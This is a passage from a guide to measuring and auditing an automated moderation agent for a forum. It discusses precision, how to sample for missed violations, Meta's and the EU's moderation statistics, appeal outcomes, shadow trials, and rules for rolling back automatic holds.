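An audit still repeats any mistake that all the moderators share, such as misreading a dialect. The auditors should be able to answer "borderline" so that the owner can count those posts separately.

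### Seven measures

Precision measures only part of the system's performance. The owner also needs to know how long mistakes last, how many people see violations, and whether reviewers actually examine the cases.

| Measure | What it misses | How it can look better without any improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of holds | Violations that the agent never held, and how long mistakes lasted | Hold more obvious spam |
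| Hours that permitted posts spent hidden | Whether anyone would have read them in those hours | Count only the posts that moderators release |
| Views of violating posts before the hold | Violations that the agent never held | Stop holding posts that already have many views |
| 95th-percentile review time | The slowest 5% of reviews, and the quality of all of them | Leave out holds that expire |
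| Share of holds that expire | Decisions that moderators made without reading the post | Lengthen the review window, or restart it at each escalation |
| Overturn rate on review | Mistaken holds that moderators confirm | Encourage moderators to agree with the agent |
| Overturn rate on appeal | Mistakes whose authors don't appeal | Reject more appeals |

Suppose the invented forum starts holding 2,000 advertisements a day, and 99% of those holds are correct. Its overall precision rises from 47% to 82%, even though it still makes the 498 earlier mistakes and adds 20 new ones. The owner should therefore calculate precision separately for each rule.

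Precision also stays the same when the moderators go home, even though permitted posts then stay hidden for hours instead of minutes. The total hours that permitted posts spend hidden does rise, but it has to include posts that are never released. If 100 of the day's 498 permitted posts are removed automatically when their holds expire, a total that counts only released posts leaves them out. Counting each as hidden for the 24 hours in which people read a thread would add 2,400 hours.

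If the review window is one hour and the software drops expired holds from the statistics, the 95th percentile review time can never exceed an hour, even if half the holds expire before a moderator reviews them. The owner should count every expired hold as a wait of more than an hour.

If 5,000 people see a threat before the agent hides it, the third measure rises by 5,000 views, but it leaves out views of threats that the agent never notices. Facebook (2019) gave harmful posts that go undetected and unreported as a reason to measure *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to violating content. Prevalence counts all views equally, though one view by the target of a threat may matter more than a thousand by strangers.

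### Looking for missed violations

An audit of held posts can't show what the agent missed. At the loose threshold, the agent misses 50 violations a day among the 99,052 posts it doesn't hold, or about one in 2,000. A random sample of 10,000 of these posts would contain about five violations.

Five missed violations are too few for a precise estimate. If the auditors find exactly five, the daily total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 116, which puts recall between 80% and 97%. Reading the sample takes 28 hours at ten seconds a post.

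The owner can save time by reading more of the posts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 posts a day fall in that range and contain 40 of the 50 missed violations (invented figures again). By reading a sample of 500, the owner would find about ten violations in less than an hour and a half.

This shortcut misses violations that the agent confidently scores as harmless, such as threats in slang it doesn't recognize. If the auditors also read 2,000 of the other posts and find nothing, there could still be about 145 such violations a day. So the forum has to keep sampling low-scoring posts and combine several weeks of results. Reports from members also help, since each one that a moderator upholds against a visible post identifies a violation the agent missed.

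### Meta's figures for 2025

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision (the share of removals that were correct) above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. It also said that it had mistakenly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content posted. Both can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. If a tenth of those removals were mistakes, they made up less than 0.1% of all content.

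The invented forum would have similar figures at its strict threshold, with 88% precision and one wrongly held post in 2,000. It would also miss 150 of the day's 500 severe violations, which neither figure measures. Even at the loose threshold, it would wrongly hold only five posts in 1,000, although most of the posts it hid would be wrongly held.

According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in one quarter. That is about 573,000 a day across the two platforms.

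Meta bases its estimates on samples of removed content that people label again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says two people may label an item, with a third to break ties, and the measurement covers most enforcement actions but not yet all.

A single precision figure for all removals mostly reflects spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violating its rules on violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of content as spam and 8 million as threats, and that 95% of the spam removals and 60% of the threat removals were correct. Overall precision would be 94%, even though 40% of the threat removals were mistakes.

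To avoid this problem when it counts its mistakes, Meta calculates precision separately for narrower categories and adds up the results. It therefore has at least some of the figures by category, but its summaries give only one percentage for each platform. They also leave out precision by language and how long wrongly removed posts stayed down.

A company can also reduce its mistakes by removing fewer posts. If it removes 75% fewer posts with the same precision, it makes 75% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75% in enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta had been removing less content that year, so the fall alone doesn't show that its judgments had improved.

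### The late-2025 bug and later reports

In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". The summary doesn't specify how long the period was, which rules were involved or how many posts Meta restored.

If there were still usually about 573,000 wrongful removals a day, doubling that number for one day would have added more than half a million but raised the quarter's total by only about 1%. An owner who looks only at quarterly averages would probably miss such a fault, which is a good reason to count holds daily for each rule.

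Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026, a clear improvement for Instagram. Meta also reported that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year, and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

The fall in nudity is harder to interpret because Meta was changing how it measured prevalence. In March it had said its next reports would reflect the use of AI in this measurement. Meta had already said that an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, came from changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Social Media Today found it hard to tell whether similar increases in the third quarter of 2025 meant anything.

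A forum can guard against this by keeping a few hundred labelled posts and testing every new auditor or measuring tool on them. Because the posts stay the same, any change in the results comes from the measurement.

Outsiders have checked parts of Meta's reporting. A group of experts reviewed Facebook's metrics in 2019, but the group didn't audit the labelling or have unrestricted access to the company's systems, according to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019). The accounting firm EY later examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that they were "fairly stated, in all material respects", as quoted in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*.

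Meta didn't publish global precision until late 2025, so neither review covers it. The company also publishes independent audits of its compliance with the Digital Services Act, but an outside group would have to draw its own random sample of removed posts and relabel it to test the 90% figure directly.

### What European complaints show

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, so more detail is available for the European Union (EU). Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU, 19.3 million of them automatically. Users complained about 2.25 million removals, and Meta restored 786,000 items after complaints.

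Meta restored content after 35% of complaints, but it restored only 3% of what it had removed. Neither percentage is the error rate, because the 35% covers only removals that people complained about, and using the 3% assumes that every removal without a complaint was correct. Meta also cautions that some restored content wasn't removed by mistake and that some mistaken removals are never reversed.

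The percentages below come from Meta's counts. They are approximate, because some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removals that drew a complaint | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 4% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 3% | 94% |
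| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 18% | 16% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 0.4 million | 15% | 46% |

Very few people appealed cybersecurity removals, but nearly everyone who did got the content back. Either those few had unusually good cases, or many others had good cases and did not appeal. Finding out which would require a random audit of removals. Meta also restored almost 26,000 items it had removed for child exploitation, which is worrying for a different reason, since that is one of the most serious accusations a platform can make.

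Meta also reports the share of automatically removed Facebook content that it later restored in each EU language. The share ranges from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The software may be worse at Maltese, but Maltese speakers may also complain more often, or their reviewers may restore content more readily.

The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram is 4.1%, which is lower than the rate for any single language. The overall rate may include the 105 million EU accounts that Facebook closed automatically, which would lower it if few of them were restored. An owner who compared each language with the overall rate would think they were all doing badly.

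The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide. That is fast, but it is measured from the complaint, so it leaves out the time before an author noticed the removal. The median also doesn't show how long the slower half took.

### Automated decisions in the EU database

The Commission's public database holds the statements of reasons that platforms submit for individual decisions, including whether each decision was automated. The eight largest social platforms submitted 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

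Those labels haven't been reliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites research finding that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. The Commission introduced common reporting templates in July 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues still found problems with the data from all eight platforms. The median delay between a decision and its statement reaching the database was 31 days for X and nearly 18 days for TikTok.

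Even accurate labels wouldn't show which decisions were wrong. The database excludes personal data, and nobody can use it to find the post behind a statement. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) found no field in the database's format that allows anyone to reconstruct a decision from the record. A forum's private log can keep the post and its context, so its auditors don't have this problem.

### Why reversal rates differ so much

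Across all platforms, users won reversals of 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions they appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of platforms' own reports, shows that users won 39% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 alone.

Platforms differ widely from that average. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users complained about, YouTube 10% and the online fashion retailer SHEIN 94%. YouTube may make better initial decisions, judge complaints more harshly or receive more unfounded ones. The last explanation is plausible because YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same half-year, although YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded.

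Users who lose can turn to an independent out-of-court body. In the same tally, these bodies decided 85.5% of 7,770 disputes against the platforms, which looks like devastating evidence against platforms' decisions. Most of it is probably procedural. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) shows how one of these bodies, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other services, reached about 10,300 decisions:

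| Outcome | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Default decision for the user, because the platform didn't supply the content | 72% |
| Decision against the platform after reviewing the content | 17% |
| Decision for the platform after reviewing the content | 12% |

Users won 88% of all these decisions but only 59% of those in which the staff saw the content. For removed posts, the figure was 52%. Even the 52% isn't an error rate for all removals, since people choose which disputes to bring.

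The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review the content in fewer than 150 cases. It sided with the user in 35% of the cases it reviewed.

Decisions took 65 days on average and don't bind the platforms, which often don't tell the centre whether they have complied. This route might clear the person who wrote the football reply, but not in time for people to read his reply before Saturday. An owner who wants to know how often holds are wrong has to audit them while the posts are still timely.

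### A trial without holds

A trial can reveal a bad threshold before the agent hides anything. During the trial, the software records every hold the agent would have made but leaves the posts visible. Meta does this before it fully launches new automated tools, and has people check the results on current content as well as the older material used in training.

The trial should last long enough to include the forum's busiest day. Because the posts stay up, the owner can also count their views and later estimate how many readers a post loses when it is held. Ordinary moderation has to continue during the trial, and an auditor who finds a real threat should act on it at once.

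The owner should set the pass mark before seeing the results. Overall precision is a poor measure of the doubtful holds, so a better test is to audit, for each rule, 200 posts that scored just above the threshold. By the threshold formula, at least 5% of the posts sampled for the threat rule should be violations, and at least 80% of those sampled for the insult rule. If the auditors find only 120 insults among the 200 posts (60%), the insult threshold is too low.

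A trial can't show how members will react. Once posts start disappearing, some people will change their wording to avoid the agent, and others will stop posting. Moderators may also judge a post differently when they know it is already hidden.

### A limited launch

The agent can start with one rule, preferably for suspected spam, and hold posts only while reviewers are on duty. Few holds will then expire, and a fault will affect only a small part of the forum.

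For rules against mild violations, the software can hold a random half of the posts that the agent flags and leave the other half visible in the review queue. Comparing the two halves shows how many views of violating posts the holds prevented and how many readers they kept from permitted posts. The owner shouldn't do this with threats, because it would leave some of them visible and expose their targets to harm.

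### Weekly audits

After the launch, the forum can audit 400 held posts a week. The owner can learn very little about small groups from a purely random sample. If 30 of the week's 6,636 held posts are in Welsh, the sample will contain about two of them. The auditors should read all 30, and the owner should weight them by their share of all held posts when calculating the overall result. The Oversight Board similarly warns companies against relying on combined tests in which English is overrepresented.

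Splitting the sample by rule and language makes each estimate less precise. With four rules and five languages, a weekly sample of 400 posts leaves 20 for each combination, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Combining five weeks of audits gives 100 posts for each and a margin of about ten points. With 20 combinations, about one a week will also fall outside its normal range by chance, so one bad result in a small group should prompt a larger sample before any change to the threshold.

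Sudden faults need a quicker signal. After launching a tool, Meta watches the number of automatic actions, the number of appeals and the share of appeals it grants. If something looks abnormal, engineers may investigate, people may label a fresh sample, or Meta may retire the tool. Daily counts like these would catch many bugs, but they are less reliable where few people appeal, as with spam, so they work best alongside the random audits.

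### When to change course

It is easier to agree on a response before anyone has to defend a bad result. For the invented forum, the conditions could be:

| What the forum finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| In two audits in a row, too few of the posts just above a rule's threshold are violations | Raises that threshold |
| More than 1% of the week's held posts wait over an hour | Adds reviewers at the times when the long waits occurred |
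| More than 5% of a day's holds expire | Stops new holds under the milder rules until reviewers catch up |
| A larger sample confirms that the agent can barely tell violations from permitted posts in one language | Withdraws its power to hide posts in that language |
| Holds under one rule double in a day, with no similar rise in members' reports | Suspends holds under that rule and checks 50 of them immediately |
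| Audits or upheld reports show that the agent is missing more violations | Finds out which kind, then lowers the threshold or corrects the instructions |

The response to a sudden doubling begins before a second audit. Fifty posts are enough to detect a drop in precision from 88% to 40%, though not to measure it exactly.

Withdrawing the agent's power to hide threats is riskier than withdrawing its power to hide spam, because real threats will then stay visible until a person reviews them. The agent should still flag them, and the forum should have an extra moderator on call. Anyone on duty should be able to switch off the holds, even when the owner is asleep.

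Before turning automatic holds back on, the forum should run another short trial without them. It should do the same after a new model version or a substantial change to the rules, because the earlier audits were of a system it no longer runs.
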